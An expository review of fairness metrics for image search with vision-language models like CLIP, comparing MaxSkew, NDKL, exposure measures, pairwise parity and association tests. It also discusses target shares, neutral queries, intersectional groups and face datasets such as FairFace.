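Schumacher and colleagues checked eleven measures against thirteen properties that a fairness measure might be expected to have. They did not test NDKL, but they did test rKL, which had only one of the properties, a fixed range of possible scores. NDKL does not have a fixed range, since a list containing only members of one group scores 4.6 if that group's target is 1% and 6.9 if it is 0.1%.

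A swap near the top of a ranking should change the score more than the same kind of swap lower down, but neither rKL nor NDKL guarantees this. rKL fails partly because it ignores most positions. NDKL does not ignore them, but it fails too. In the list man, woman, man, man, woman, with equal targets for men and women, swapping the first two people leaves NDKL unchanged, while swapping the last two lowers it.

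NDKL also lacks the property that moving a member of the protected group above someone else always improves the score. This is less of a defect, because the property assumes that the aim is to protect one group. A researcher who wants the results to match a target has reason to count over-representation of women as a departure too.

Exposure-based measures do better on these tests. They weight each position by the attention it receives, add up the weights of the positions a group occupies and divide by the size of the group. The exposure difference is one group's result minus the other's. Here it uses the same weights as NDKL. Pairwise statistical parity, another measure in the comparison, is the share of woman-man pairs in which the woman ranks higher minus the share in which the man does. Both measures are negative below when men have the advantage.

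| List | MaxSkew@4 | NDKL | Exposure difference | Pairwise parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man, man, woman, woman | 0 | 0.452 | -0.350 | -1 |
| man, woman, man, woman | 0 | 0.282 | -0.219 | -0.5 |
| man, woman, woman, man | 0 | 0.282 | -0.150 | 0 |
| woman, woman, man, man | 0 | 0.452 | 0.350 | 1 |

NDKL gives the second and third lists the same score, even though a man comes first in every pair of the second list, while a woman comes first in the second pair of the third list, which partly offsets the men's advantage. The exposure difference distinguishes the two lists. It also shows the direction of the imbalance and averages 0 over random orders, which makes a real model's score easier to interpret. But its range of possible values shrinks as lists get longer, and its signed scores, like those of Bias@K, can cancel when averaged over queries.

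Schumacher and colleagues suggest that pairwise parity may be the best choice when a ranking includes the whole population, unless the top positions should count for more. A bias test that ranks every face in a gallery fits this description. Pairwise parity always runs from -1 to 1, regardless of list length or group sizes, so it avoids NDKL's comparison problems. But it treats all positions alike and handles only two groups at a time.

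A single difference is not enough to compare seven racial groups. For single rankings, Raj and Ekstrand (2020), in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, recommend attention-weighted rank fairness, which compares each group's share of total attention with a target. It accepts any number of groups, any target and any pattern of attention, so a researcher can use much steeper weights than NDKL's. Schumacher and colleagues are less favourable because the version they tested had only one of their properties, the same one as rKL. Raj and Ekstrand judge metrics by their flexibility and ability to cope with incomplete data, while Schumacher and colleagues look at mathematical behaviour.

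Raj and Ekstrand left rKL and its relatives out of their experiments because of missing group labels and other practical problems. For example, a list with fewer than ten labelled people would count as perfectly fair because the first check comes at position 10. Most of this criticism does not apply to NDKL on face datasets, because nearly every image has a label, its checks start at position 1, and Z does not depend on the labels.

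Exposure-based measures have another advantage when some images match the query better than others. Some versions compare each group's exposure with its average relevance, so a group can have more exposure if its images are more relevant. In a search for "doctor" among photographs of people at work, this would distinguish a preference for men from a preference for people who are visibly doctors. For a neutral query on a gallery of faces, researchers assume that all faces are equally relevant, so these versions give the same results as the simpler exposure measures.

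## Choosing the groups, the fair shares and the neutral queries

A researcher has to make three choices before calculating a MaxSkew or NDKL score: which groups to compare, what share of the results each group should have, and which queries should produce those shares. The formulas work with any choices, but Geyik and colleagues write that ethical, social and legal considerations should guide the choice of target shares.

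### Three possible targets

Suppose a gallery contains 750 photographs of men and 250 of women. Of these, 150 show doctors, 90 of them men and 60 women. A researcher searches for "doctor" and looks at the top 100 photographs. Equal shares would mean 50 men and 50 women. Matching the whole gallery would mean 75 men and 25 women, while matching only the photographs of doctors would mean 60 men and 40 women. The table gives the MaxSkew@100 of each result under each target, with the favoured group in brackets.

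| Top 100 | Target: equal shares | Target: whole gallery | Target: photographs of doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 men, 25 women | 0.405 (men) | 0 | 0.223 (men) |
| 60 men, 40 women | 0.182 (men) | 0.470 (women) | 0 |
| 50 men, 50 women | 0 | 0.693 (women) | 0.223 (women) |

A list of 100 images with 60 men over-represents men compared with equal shares, over-represents women compared with the gallery's shares, and matches the third standard. A random ranking would return 75 men and 25 women on average, so its MaxSkew would be about 0.405 (ln 1.5) against equal shares and close to 0 against the gallery's shares.

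Each target reflects a different idea of fairness. Geyik and colleagues link the whole-gallery target to statistical parity, also called demographic parity, which requires that people have the same chance of appearing in the results whatever their group. In the example, 10% of the men and 10% of the women would appear. They link the target based on matching candidates to equal opportunity, which applies the same rule only to qualified people, here the doctors. Two thirds of the male doctors and two thirds of the female doctors would appear.

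Equal shares satisfy neither principle in this gallery, because a woman's photograph would be three times as likely to appear as a man's. The argument for equal shares is that the person searching sees only the results page. If people learn from a page of male doctors that doctors are men, they would learn it even if the gallery was mostly male too.

The term "statistical parity" doesn't reliably indicate which target a paper used. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* uses it to mean equal shares when discussing image generators, which have no gallery to match. If a gallery's groups are the same size, equal shares and the gallery's shares are the same target.

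In *Balancing the Picture*, Smith, Farinha and colleagues (2023) used the gallery's shares as the target for COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. Judging by the captions, its validation set has 1,275 images of men and 539 of women, so about 70% of these show men. A random ranker had a Bias@10 of 0.40, which is what a 70/30 split produces, but its MaxSkew@100 was only 0.06. With equal shares as the target, the MaxSkew would have been about 0.34. When they cut the gallery to equal numbers of men and women, the random ranker's MaxSkew@100 was 0.07, so the gallery target had already removed the effect of the imbalance.

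It also changed what a perfect score means. Smith and colleagues write that a MaxSkew of 0 implies equal representation of men and women in the results, but with their target this is true only if the gallery is balanced. On the full COCO set, a score of 0 means that about 70% of the results show men.

Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, also took their "ideal proportion" from the images used in the experiment. They measured MaxSkew@1000 on FairFace, which has roughly equal racial groups, so equal shares would have given similar race scores. The choice matters more on Flickr30K, where *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) uses the dataset's proportions for a measure it calls Skew@100, the largest absolute skew of any group. With two groups and equal targets, this is the absolute skew of the less favoured group, which is larger than the MaxSkew whenever the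 split is uneven.

Geyik and colleagues set LinkedIn's target for each search to the gender mix of the candidates who match it, partly because this target is easy to explain. A recruiter who knows the gender mix of sales associates in Anchorage will see the same mix at the top of the results. The researchers counted a search as representative if, at every point in the list, each gender had at least its target share of the candidates so far, rounded down to a whole person. Before re-ranking, 33% of searches met this standard, and 95% did afterward.

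A target based on qualified candidates is only as fair as the test of who qualifies. If women list fewer skills than men with the same experience, fewer of them will match the search, so the women's target will fall and the skew will not reflect the women who were left out. For a neutral query on a gallery of faces, this target is the same as each group's share of the gallery, because everyone in it qualifies.

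### Which queries are neutral

A target distribution makes sense only if the query's results should match it. Berg and colleagues accept that a useful model needs some associations between groups and text. They expect men to be over-represented in results for "19th century dockworker", and minority groups in results for "1960s civil rights marches". They assume in their tests that results for other queries, such as "a good person", should be independent of demographics. They apply statistical parity to these neutral queries. For the model as a whole, they aim for conditional statistical parity, which allows differences between groups that a legitimate factor explains.

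They built their queries from pairs of opposites used in psychological tests of implicit bias, such as "good" and "evil" or "smart" and "dumb". They left out "happy" and "sad", because a face can show those, and "beautiful" and "handsome", because those words are gendered. For testing, they added 23 more words, including "lazy", "heroic", "rich" and "poor".

The premise is easiest to defend for the query "a good person". Nobody has a serious reason to think that one gender or race is morally better, and a face doesn't show whether someone is good, just as it doesn't show whether they are smart. If the top 1,000 faces are mostly women, that skew can't make the result more accurate.

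For the query "19th century dockworker", a page of results showing only men is historically accurate. If the target were equal shares of men and women, this page would get the highest possible gender MaxSkew, 0.693, and a model could improve its score only by returning less accurate pictures. A target of nearly 100% men would suit this query better, but the test would then measure historical knowledge more than bias.

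Fair shares are harder to choose for occupations. Suppose women hold 10% of construction jobs and make up 20% of the results for "construction worker". Men are over-represented relative to equal shares, with a skew of 0.470, but women are over-represented relative to the workforce, with a skew of 0.693. Someone who wants search results to reflect the labour market will say these show too many women, while someone who worries that such results discourage women from the trade will say they show too few. Better workforce data would not settle this, because the disagreement is about the purpose of the results.

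Some of Berg and colleagues' adjectives raise the same difficulty. Poverty rates differ between racial groups in many countries, so "a poor person" doesn't describe every group equally often. The argument for equal shares has to be that a face is no evidence of someone's income, or that linking poverty with race does harm. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that their premise is a simplification and doesn't settle which associations are legitimate or what a fair society should look like. They advise researchers to adapt the queries to the culture and the application.

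### When groups legitimately differ

Smith and colleagues assume that activities such as skateboarding and laughing have no strong link with gender, but they make an exception for pregnancy and breastfeeding, where an equal split may be the wrong aim. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that fairness research too often treats any difference between groups as bias, though they studied text-only language models. For example, military conscription in the United States applies to men and not to women, and a model that ignores this is wrong. They also cite the images of racially diverse Nazis that Google's Gemini produced.

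Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences. They distinguish descriptive tests, which contain questions about the world as it is, from normative tests, which apply a stated view of how people ought to be treated. More than half of the benchmarks were correlation tests, which don't specify whether answers should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. They consider correlation tests useful for finding places that need investigation but too vague to judge whether a model handles group differences well.

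A search for "construction worker" is a correlation test in this sense, and the target distribution supplies the missing information. The test is descriptive if the target comes from workforce statistics and normative if it is equal shares. This answers part of the objection if researchers state and defend their target, but a model still can't improve its average score over neutral queries by recognising a real difference. With a large balanced gallery and a large k, a random ranker does well on such a test, even though it would return about as many men as women for "a pregnant person".

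Wang and colleagues deal with this in their own benchmarks by testing models on 1,000 questions that call for a distinction between groups and 1,000 that don't, and scoring both abilities. Image search could have a similar test. The formula for Skew already allows a different target for each query, as in LinkedIn's system, so researchers could set different targets for "smart person" and "19th century dockworker".

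Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) try to make the correction itself selective in *BioPro*, which extends difference awareness to image captioning and image generation. Their generator should produce men and women equally often for a neutral prompt such as "a photo of a person who works as a doctor", but follow the prompt when it asks for "a female doctor". A captioning model should avoid gendered words when the person's gender is unclear in the picture and keep them when it is clear.

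This protects explicit requests, but it doesn't solve the dockworker problem. For image generation, Lin and colleagues define a neutral prompt as one that doesn't specify gender. "19th century dockworker" is neutral by that definition, so their fairness condition would require equal numbers of men and women.

Han, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating*, decide query by query whether to balance the results. For a text query, the method works as follows:

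1. Find the image that best matches the query.
2. Compare that image's similarity to the query with its average similarity to texts that name demographic groups.
3. If the difference is below 0.02, treat the query as sensitive and push the results towards equal shares.

The gate is based on the idea that an image may be in the results because of the person's group if it matches a group label nearly as well as it matches the query. The gate opened for 99.9% of queries on UTKFace, a set of labelled faces, and 99.8% on FACET, which has people in more varied photographs, but only 0.1% on ImageNet.

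Han and colleagues counted every query on the two people datasets as needing correction, so these figures show only that the gate can separate the queries used in tests on people from those used in general image classification. They don't show whether it can separate unfair associations from legitimate ones. For example, if the gate had opened for a dockworker query on FACET, Han and colleagues would have scored that as a success. They concede that a uniform target may not suit every task. Both methods therefore still depend on a person to decide which differences are legitimate.

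### Who belongs to which group

The metrics require every person to belong to exactly one group. A test with the labels "man" and "woman" therefore has no category for non-binary people, and a race test has to put a person of mixed ancestry into one group or leave them out.

The labels usually record how someone looks to others. Smith and colleagues inferred gender from the captions and dropped any image whose captions contained both masculine and feminine words, or neither. Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) use the terms "perceived gender" and "perceived race" in *SocialCounterfactuals* and warn that such labels may not match a person's identity. Perceived labels are a reasonable choice for studying stereotypes in search results, since users also judge the people on the page by their appearance. They are a poor basis, though, for claims about how a system treats people who identify in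 a particular way.

Racial categories differ between datasets. FairFace has seven, including separate ones for East Asian and Southeast Asian people. UTKFace has five, and its "Others" category puts Latino and Middle Eastern people together. Using broader categories can completely hide an imbalance. If 700 results include 200 East Asian people, no Southeast Asian people and 100 people from each of the other five FairFace groups, MaxSkew with seven equal targets is ln 2, or 0.693. If we merge the two Asian groups and add their targets together, MaxSkew falls to 0, because the merged group's target and its share of the results are both two sevenths.

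### Combinations that separate tests miss

A model can show no skew by gender or by race and still exclude groups defined by both. Suppose a gallery has equal numbers of white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and the top 100 results contain 50 white men and 50 Black women. Half the results are men and half are white, so MaxSkew is 0 for gender and 0 for race, even though the results include no white women or Black men. If we treat the four combinations as the groups, each with a target of 25%, white men and Black women each have twice their target share, and MaxSkew is ln 2.

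Intersectional bias affects particular combinations of attributes. Geyik and colleagues noted that their framework can handle combined groups, such as every pairing of gender and age, but most work on image search has tested one attribute at a time. In *Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval*, Oesterling, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2024) found that the usual balancing methods may fail to represent such combinations proportionally. They propose a separate metric that covers many combined groups at once, and report that optimising for it often reduces retrieval accuracy only slightly.

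Combining attributes produces small groups. Two genders and FairFace's seven races make 14 groups, each with a target of about 7% if the shares are equal. A collection of real photographs may have very few pictures of, say, Middle Eastern women in a given job. Those pictures will also differ in setting, clothing and quality, and a model might respond to these differences instead of race or gender.

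### The SocialCounterfactuals experiments

Howard and colleagues got around the shortage of photographs by generating images. They wrote captions for 260 occupations, such as "A photo of an Asian female doctor". Each caption combined two of three attributes: race (six groups), gender (two groups) and physical characteristic (skinny, obese, young, old or tattooed). The image generator Stable Diffusion made a set of pictures for each occupation, using a technique that keeps the scene nearly constant while the person changes. A set that varies race and gender has 12 pictures, one for each combination.

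They generated 5.4 million images and kept 170,832, covering 158 occupations. They used CLIP for much of the filtering, first to remove images that didn't match their captions, and later to remove whole sets in which it couldn't recognise enough of the intended attributes. In a sample of race and gender images, 90.8% matched their captions before the last filter and 97.5% after it.

This design eases the problem with occupations. Every picture in the gallery for "construction worker" is meant to show a construction worker, so all the candidates qualify, and equal shares follow from equal opportunity whatever the makeup of the real workforce. But the image generator also introduces stereotypes. For "football player", it produced pictures of American football for White, Black and Latino people, and of soccer for Indian, Asian and Middle Eastern people. A model that associates the phrase with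 one of the two sports will appear to favour the races shown playing it.

For each occupation, Howard and colleagues ranked all its images against a neutral text such as "A construction worker" and set K to the number of combined groups. With 12 groups, a perfectly balanced top 12 has one image from each group. MaxSkew is then the logarithm of the number of images from the most frequent group. If that group has three images, MaxSkew is ln 3, or 1.099.

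They tested six models and, for three of them (CLIP, FLAVA and ALIP), reported averages over a held-out fifth of the occupations. The table adds the average that a random order would produce, calculated for a large gallery with equal groups. This average would be somewhat lower for a small gallery.

| Combined attributes | Groups and K | Random order | CLIP | FLAVA | ALIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
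| Physical characteristic and gender | 10 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 1.28 |
| Race and gender | 12 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.40 |
| Physical characteristic and race | 30 | 1.23 | 1.19 | 1.12 | 1.55 |

Howard and colleagues conclude that all six models are significantly skewed. This looks right for ALIP, but CLIP and FLAVA score no higher than a random order would. Even a random order looks skewed, because twelve images are too few to represent twelve groups evenly by chance. Every model's scores also rise with the number of groups, as a random order's do, so the table is weak evidence that bias is worse for one pair of attributes than for another.

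CLIP and FLAVA may still be biased. Both had a MaxSkew of exactly 0 for several occupations, and a random order would spread results perfectly over 12 groups only about once in 19,000 attempts. The zeros probably occur because all the pictures in a set share a scene. If one scene fits the query especially well, all its versions rank high together, which puts one member of each group near the top. A model whose rankings didn't depend on race or gender might therefore score well below 1.02, so CLIP's score could include some real bias, though the published averages don't show how much.

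Howard and colleagues also compare CLIP's scores with its 0.269 on VISOGENDER, and say their dataset reveals much more skew than single-attribute datasets. But VISOGENDER has only two groups. With 12 groups, the maximum possible score rises to ln 12, or 2.485, and chance alone adds far more skew than it does with two.

For "doctor", the combined groups revealed a difference between models that a gender test would have missed. SLIP, OpenCLIP, LaCLIP and ALIP all strongly favoured men, but OpenCLIP returned mostly Asian men while the other three favoured Indian men. CLIP returned slightly more women than men and no Black women. The absence of Black women means little by itself, since a random top 12 leaves out any particular group about 35% of the time.

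The researchers also measured gender skew separately within each race. For CLIP, it was nearly twice as high among images of Indian people as among images of Latino people. This pattern may depend on which images are used. *Probing Intersectional Biases in Vision-Language Models with Counterfactual Examples* (Howard, Madasu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study with three models, found that CLIP's gender skew was highest for Middle Eastern people. The earlier images had not gone through the final filter, and in a sample of such unfiltered images, 12% of those meant to show Middle Eastern women did not show a woman. Such mislabeled images may explain part of the difference between the two results.

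## What association tests measure and what rankings add

MaxSkew and NDKL depend on the order of the images, while an association test compares average cosine similarities regardless of order. Researchers used association tests on word embeddings years before CLIP appeared, and Berg and colleagues tried one on CLIP before choosing ranking metrics.

### From reaction times to cosine similarities

Association tests imitate the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists introduced in 1998. In that test, participants sort words into paired categories as quickly as they can. People are faster when flowers are paired with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant words than when the pairing is reversed. Psychologists treat the difference in speed as a measure of how strongly people associate the categories.

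Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, replaced reaction times with cosine similarities. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) compares two sets of target words, such as 25 flowers and 25 insects, by their similarity to two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones. Berg and colleagues adapted it to CLIP by using texts as the targets and photographs of two groups as the attributes. For gender, the calculation has four steps:

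1. For each text, take its mean cosine similarity to the photographs of men and subtract its mean similarity to the photographs of women. This is the text's differential association.
2. Average the differential associations within each set of texts, and subtract the second set's average from the first's.
3. Divide the result by the standard deviation of the differential associations of all the texts. This gives the effect size, d.
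4. Divide the pooled texts into two equal sets in every possible way and repeat step 2 each time. The p-value is the share of these divisions that give a larger difference than the real one. This is a permutation test.

If X and Y are the two sets of texts, the effect size is:

d = (mean association of X - mean association of Y) ÷ standard deviation over X and Y together

Suppose the texts are "a photo of a smart person" and three others like it, with these invented similarities:

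| Word in the text | Mean similarity to men | Mean similarity to women | Differential association |
|---|---|---|---|
| smart | 0.250 | 0.244 | 0.006 |
| clever | 0.247 | 0.243 | 0.004 |
| dumb | 0.241 | 0.240 | 0.001 |
| stupid | 0.238 | 0.239 | -0.001 |

The average is 0.005 for the two flattering texts and 0 for the two unflattering ones. The standard deviation of all four values is 0.0027, so d is 1.86, out of a maximum of 2. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.8 is already a large effect. But there are only six ways to divide four texts into a first pair and a second pair, so chance alone would produce the most extreme division one time in six. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) also notes that a large effect size does not guarantee significance. With eight texts in each set, there are 12,870 possible divisions, so a p-value below 0.001 becomes possible.

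The p-value in this version depends on the number of texts. A larger gallery makes the averages more precise but adds no new ways to divide the texts. A significant result therefore means the pattern is unlikely to come from a chance grouping of the words. The test does not assess whether the pattern would hold for other faces.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found large effects in GloVe, a set of word embeddings built from web text. Flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words (d = 1.50), European American names were closer than African American names to pleasant words (1.41), and male names were closer than female names to career words (1.81). The corresponding effect for careers in human participants was 0.72, but the researchers warn against comparing the two figures because the human one reflects variation between people and the GloVe one reflects variation between words.

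WEAT also compares two sets of texts, so a shift that is the same for both sets cancels out. If every photograph of a man were 0.010 closer to all four texts in the table, d would still be 1.86. But photographs of men would rise in the image search rankings for all four queries, and MaxSkew could rise for each.

Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) found a shift of this kind in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, when they compared synthetic faces with neutral texts such as "a photo of a person". CLIP gave Asian women significantly higher similarities than all other groups and Black men significantly lower ones. They subtracted these neutral similarities from later measurements to isolate the effect of each adjective. This is sensible for studying what CLIP associates with "friendly", but the general shift still affects the results when someone searches for "a photo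 of a friendly person".

### Tests for sentences and images

WEAT was built for single words, but CLIP's queries are usually sentences. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) had already tried to extend WEAT to sentences with the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). They put WEAT's words into sentences that added as little meaning as possible, such as "This is Katie." and "There is love.", and applied the same formulas to the sentence embeddings.

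Some results made little sense. One test measured whether mathematics was more closely associated with male terms than art was, and another did the same for science. The two tests should give similar results, but for BERT, a widely used language model, the p-values were 0.00001 for mathematics and 0.14 for science. For GPT, another language model, they were 0.89 and 0.0001. May and colleagues suggest that the sentence templates, which were meant to carry no meaning, may carry some, or that cosine similarity may be a poor measure for these encoders. They also stress that their test can detect bias but cannot show its absence.

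The Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT) uses pictures for all four sets. In *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, Steed and Caliskan (2020) applied it to two models trained on unlabeled images. Eight of the 15 tests matched biases documented in people. The other seven were not significant, but they used small samples of pictures, so they are only weak evidence that the models were unbiased. A positive result extends from the pictures tested to a whole social group only if those pictures represent the group well.

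*Measuring Social Biases in Grounded Vision and Language Embeddings* (2020) extended association tests to models that combine images and text. Researchers have since used the tests to measure bias in CLIP on attributes that face datasets do not label, such as religion. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes a study in which CLIP associated images representing Islam with words like "terrorist" more strongly than it did images representing Christianity.

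### Why Berg and colleagues preferred rankings

Berg and colleagues measured gender bias with WEAT, MaxSkew and NDKL across three of CLIP's image encoders (ResNet-50, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16), two face datasets (FairFace and UTKFace), and several templates with slightly different wording. For WEAT, they filled the templates with word sets from the original WEAT study.

The WEAT effect had one sign on FairFace and the opposite sign on UTKFace. Small changes to the template also changed the sign within each dataset. A researcher could therefore have reported a bias in either direction by choosing the wording. Berg and colleagues concluded that WEAT was unsuitable for vision-language models. They found MaxSkew@1000 and NDKL more consistent and used them for the rest of the study.

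The comparison supports this conclusion less firmly than it appears to, because WEAT and the ranking metrics used different texts. Berg and colleagues say the results are therefore not directly comparable, and present them only to illustrate how much the scores vary. They also suggest that WEAT may have failed because it was designed for single words. If so, the failure would be a reason not to use WEAT on long prompts, rather than a reason to avoid comparing averages in general.

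The ranking metrics also had a built-in advantage, because they don't show which group is favoured. If a new template reverses the bias, the WEAT effect changes sign and looks unstable, while MaxSkew and NDKL may stay the same. The size of the ranking scores also varied across datasets. For the ViT-B/16 encoder, MaxSkew@1000 was 0.233 on FairFace but 0.034 on UTKFace. A fairer comparison would use the same texts for both kinds of test and a signed ranking measure, such as Bias@K or men's skew.

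A change of sign is more serious when the effects are large. A move from 0.05 to -0.05 would be ordinary noise around zero, but a move from 1 to -1 would be a contradiction. Hausladen and colleagues also calculated WEAT, MaxSkew and NDKL on FairFace, UTKFace and a set of synthetic faces, and judged the synthetic scores similar to those from real photographs on all the metrics. They wanted to check that the synthetic faces were realistic, so this is only indirect evidence that WEAT can give usable results on CLIP.

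### What an average can miss

A better reason to use rankings is that a search shows only the highest-scoring images, and you can't tell much about those images from an average. Suppose a gallery has equal numbers of men and women, with the same mean similarity to a query. Each group's scores are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1.0 for women and 1.2 for men, in arbitrary units. The query's differential association is 0, so an association test detects no bias.

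The top 5% of the gallery consists of everyone who scores more than about 1.815 above the mean. About 3.5% of the women and 6.5% of the men do, so men make up 65% of the results. With equal targets, MaxSkew is ln (0.65 ÷ 0.50), or about 0.27. This is larger than CLIP's gender score on FairFace, without any difference in means. The imbalance grows as the cutoff gets stricter:

| Part of the gallery | Share of men | MaxSkew |
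|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 76% | 0.42 |
| Top 5% | 65% | 0.27 |
| Top 20% | 55% | 0.10 |
| Top 50% | 50% | 0 |

The two kinds of test can even give opposite results. If the women's mean were 0.2 higher than the men's, an association test would show that the query favours women, but men would still make up 56% of the top 5% of the ranking.

Scores might spread out like this if the photographs of one group varied more in age, clothing or quality. The calculation doesn't show how often this happens with real models, and the result depends on the assumed shape of the distributions. If both groups had the same spread, the group with the higher mean would be overrepresented at the top of the list. For example, with standard deviations of 1.0 and a mean 0.2 higher for men, men would make up 60% of the top 5%.

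### How closely the two kinds of test agree

Association tests have the advantage of needing no choice of k or target distribution, and a gallery with more men than women does not by itself push the score away from zero. They also show the direction of the association and include a significance test. MaxSkew's definition doesn't include one, even though the metric is positive for most random orders. Researchers could add a significance test by shuffling the photographs' gender labels many times and recalculating the score each time.

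*A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) advises caution about WEAT results, citing a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and co-authors that the test systematically overestimates bias.

*Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how far association tests predict search results. The study covers two sizes of CLIP, plus BLIP-2, and six groups: Asian, Black and White men and women. Its face images are based on the Chicago Face Database, in which people state their own race and gender and pose against a plain background. The researchers blended pairs of faces from the same group to produce enough images to sample 1,000 per group.

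They used a version of the test that gives a score to one item at a time. For a photograph of a Black woman, it works like this:

1. Subtract the photograph's mean similarity to 25 very negative words from its mean similarity to 25 very positive words, with each word placed in a neutral sentence.
2. Divide by the standard deviation of its similarities to all 50. This is the association score.
3. Rank sentences containing 20,000 words by their similarity to the photograph, take the top 500 and average the words' pleasantness as rated by people. This is the retrieval score.
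4. Repeat for all 1,000 photographs of Black women and calculate the rank correlation between the two scores.

Other experiments used text to retrieve images. In the one closest to a MaxSkew test, the association score measured how much closer a word was to photographs of one group than to photographs of all the groups. The retrieval score was that group's share of the 500 highest-ranked faces out of 6,000. The two scores had an average correlation of 0.78.

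The correlation averaged 0.83 over all 114 analyses, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Forty-two of the analyses were baselines that checked, for example, whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words. Leaving them out barely changes the average, because the four experiments on bias had average correlations of 0.81, 0.78, 0.91 and 0.78. The weakest correlations were BLIP-2's in one of the experiments, at 0.51 for texts naming Asian men and 0.53 for texts naming Black men.

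Association tests and rankings measure related things. Both start from the same cosine similarities, and a word that is closer on average to one group usually returns more images of that group. Association tests are therefore a reasonable way to choose which queries to examine more closely.

Even a high correlation between the two scores doesn't make them interchangeable. It shows that they rise together across words, but not that they reach their fair values on the same words. If men's similarities had the wider spread on every query, as in the calculation above, words with a stronger male association would still return more men. The correlation could then be nearly perfect even though men made up 65% of the top 5% whenever the association was zero.

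The design probably also favoured agreement, because standardised portraits allow less difference in spread than ordinary photographs do, and 500 out of 6,000 is a large cutoff. Ghate and colleagues measured group shares and average pleasantness, not MaxSkew or NDKL, so the correlation with those metrics is unknown. It might be lower, since both discard the direction of the bias.

Ghate and colleagues also found stronger correlations in the larger CLIP model. For photographs of White women, for example, the correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.78 in the smaller model. They interpret this as a sign that bias propagates more as models grow. But a higher correlation only means that the association score predicts the retrieval score better. A model with small biases could have a higher correlation than one with large biases.

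The findings apply to models used without further training. In earlier work that Ghate and colleagues cite, bias in a vision-language model's embeddings did not consistently predict the model's bias after training for a specific task.

### Classifying people as criminals or animals

Researchers also test CLIP as a classifier, which compares one photograph with many texts and picks the closest text, whereas a ranking compares many photographs with one text. If some of the texts are degrading, researchers can count how often the model picks them for photographs of each group.

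CLIP's developers used this method in *Evaluating CLIP* (2021), an audit based on 10,000 FairFace images. Berg and colleagues repeated it on FairFace's validation set with the ViT-B/16 encoder. Their list had 21 labels: 14 combinations of race and gender, four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). The table gives the percentage of each group's photographs that received each kind of label.

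| Group | Crime-related, original audit | Crime-related, Berg and colleagues | Non-human, original audit | Non-human, Berg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4 | 3.0 | 14.4 | 0.2 |
| White | 24.9 | 26.9 | 5.5 | 0.2 |
| Indian | 24.4 | 2.7 | 7.6 | 0.0 |
| Latino | 10.8 | 4.8 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7 | 8.8 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| East Asian | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

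In the original audit, CLIP gave one in seven photographs of Black people a non-human label, far more than for any other group. This almost disappeared when Berg and colleagues repeated the audit. The rate of crime-related labels also fell from 24.4% to 2.7% for Indian people, but rose slightly for White people. The original audit used a larger encoder, ViT-L/14, and Berg and colleagues could not tell whether it had put the labels in a sentence. They put "a photo of a" before each label, as is standard in tests of CLIP, and found that accuracy fell considerably without it. Either difference could have changed the results, so classification tests seem no more robust to the set-up than WEAT.

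The list of labels matters as much as the wording. *Evaluating CLIP* reports that adding the label "child" changed the results sharply, since it gave photographs of young people another label to match. This competition between labels may also explain the high rates of crime-related labels for White people. Ghate and colleagues note that writers often leave whiteness unstated, writing "women" for White women. If CLIP's training data contained few captions such as "a white man", that label may fit White faces poorly, and "suspicious person" could score higher without an especially strong link between White people and crime.

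Classification and ranking tests can therefore give different results for the same model. A model might never label a photo "criminal" because another label always scores higher, but a search for "a photo of a criminal" would still rank someone first. Classification tests are more relevant to systems that tag photographs automatically, and ranking tests to search engines.

Error rates also do not measure how much harm a label does. Calling a Black person a gorilla repeats a racist insult with a long history, so it is worse than most other classification errors. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) therefore pairs its audit of racial classification in multimodal models with a historical analysis.

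## Face-image datasets and what the tests have found

To calculate MaxSkew or NDKL, a researcher needs a gallery in which every person has a gender or race label. Few such galleries exist, and many published scores for CLIP come from FairFace, UTKFace or PATA.

### FairFace and UTKFace

FairFace consists of 108,501 photographs of faces, cropped so closely that little else is visible. They come from YFCC-100M, a large collection of Flickr images. Each is labelled with a gender (male or female), an age bracket and one of seven racial groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern or Latino. Seth and colleagues report 86,700 training images and 10,954 validation images. Most bias tests use the validation set as their gallery.

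Berg and colleagues wrongly describe the FairFace images as synthetic. They write that a generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of image generator, produced the faces, and that only the GAN's training images came from Flickr. *FairDeDup* (Slyman, Lee and colleagues) and *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) both describe the images themselves as coming from the Flickr collection, which makes them photographs of real people. The mistake does not affect Berg and colleagues' scores, but it undermines their ethical argument that FairFace preserves privacy because of its "synthetic nature". They warn of privacy risks only for UTKFace, although the same concern about consent applies to both datasets.

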